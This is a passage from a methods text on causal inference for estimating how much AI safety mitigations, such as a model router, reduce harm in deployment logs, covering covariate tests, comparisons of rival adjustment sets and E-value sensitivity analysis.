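1. Z is associated with the treatment, given the other covariates.
2. Z is not associated with the outcome, given the treatment and the other covariates.

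If such a covariate exists, the set is sufficient both with and without Z. The proof assumes that the covariates precede the treatment, the treatment is measured without error, selection into the data causes no bias, and no effects cancel exactly.

In the router graph from the case for small sets, app version can serve as Z, with risk score and date as the other covariates. Old versions cannot switch models, so their messages are always untreated. Some messages from new versions are also untreated, but for other reasons. If an unrecorded cause of harm influences those reasons, untreated messages from old and new versions will differ in that cause, and so in their harm rates. If harm does not vary with version among messages with the same treatment, score and date, such a cause is unlikely.

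The test cannot validate a minimal set, because score and date each predict routing and are associated with harm for legitimate reasons, the same pattern a hidden confounder would produce. This is a reason to record more covariates than the final adjustment uses. App version, for example, is a poor covariate to adjust for because it can amplify bias, but it is useful for testing the others.

It also treats the absence of an association as evidence, which is risky when data are scarce. Hartwig and colleagues applied the test to data on 2,562 people in Brazil to see whether eight covariates removed the confounding between body length at age two and intelligence at 30. Two covariates passed convincingly. But if confounding had caused the entire remaining association, the test would have had only a 65% chance of detecting it with at least one of the two. The test could easily have the same weakness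 on a log with a few hundred harmful outputs.

### Comparing rival sets

When a causal graph implies several sufficient sets of covariates, adjusting for any of them should give the same effect estimate, apart from chance. *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment* (2022) turns this into a formal test of the graph. A formal test is needed because estimates from the same log share most of their random error, so two estimates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap.

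In the router graph, adjusting for score and date should give the same estimate as adjusting for prompt and date. If unrecorded earlier turns affect both the score and harm, the two estimates will usually differ, and the analyst will know that the graph is missing an arrow. Agreement is weaker evidence that the graph is correct, because both sets may omit the same confounder. For example, if an employer's policy influences both routing and harm but is in neither set, both estimates could be wrong by the same amount.

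### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis accepts that a confounder may be missing and asks how strong it would need to be to account for the result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a hidden confounder by two numbers. One, T, is how many times more common some level of it is in one treatment group than in the other. The other, H, is how many times higher the risk of harm is at its worst level than at its best. Both apply among messages that are alike on the recorded covariates. The confounder can change the ratio of the two harm rates by at most a factor of

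T × H / (T + H − 1).

If the harm rate with the mitigation is half the rate without it, a hidden confounder needs a factor of at least 2 to explain the whole difference. Setting T and H to the same value x gives x² / (2x − 1) = 2, so x = 2 + √2, or about 3.4, which is called the E-value. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) defines the E-value as the lowest value the larger of the two associations can have if the confounder explains away the result. One association can be below 3.4 if the other is above 3.4. For example, T = 2.5 and H = 6 also give a factor of 2.

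For any reduction, let R be the harm rate without the mitigation divided by the rate with it. The E-value is then R + √(R(R − 1)):

| Apparent reduction in harm | R | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 9.5 |

Analysts should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the estimate is a 50% reduction and the interval's lower limit is a 35% reduction, the E-value for that limit is only 2.4. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* adds that the formula works for odds ratios when the outcome occurs in fewer than 15% of cases, as is true of almost any harm in a deployment log.

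In the running example, high-risk messages are about 19.5 times as common among treated messages as among untreated ones, and they are 25 times as likely to lead to harm. Both figures are far above 3.4, a value that might seem reassuring in medicine. An unrecorded confounder of that strength could change the ratio by a factor of up to 11.

The direction of the bias also matters. In that example, omitting risk can only hide the mitigation's benefit. But if the treated and untreated groups' mixes of risk were swapped, as they might be with a setting that risk-seeking users switch off, omitting risk would make a mitigation that did nothing appear to cut harm by 87%.

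Bounds that assume nothing about the confounder are too wide to be useful when harm is rare. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* also describes bounds of this kind, due to Sjölander, that use only the observed data. For the raw comparison in the running example, they allow the true ratio of harm rates to be anywhere from 0.012 to 318.

An E-value is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of how strong the missing confounders are likely to be. The recorded covariates provide a rough guide. An analyst can leave out each one in turn and calculate its associations with the mitigation and with harm, given the others. If the user's past flags have associations of 4 and 6 even among messages with the same risk score and date, an unrecorded trait with associations of 3.4 is quite plausible. If no recorded covariate has an association above 1.5, the unrecorded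 trait would have to be much stronger than any covariate in the log.
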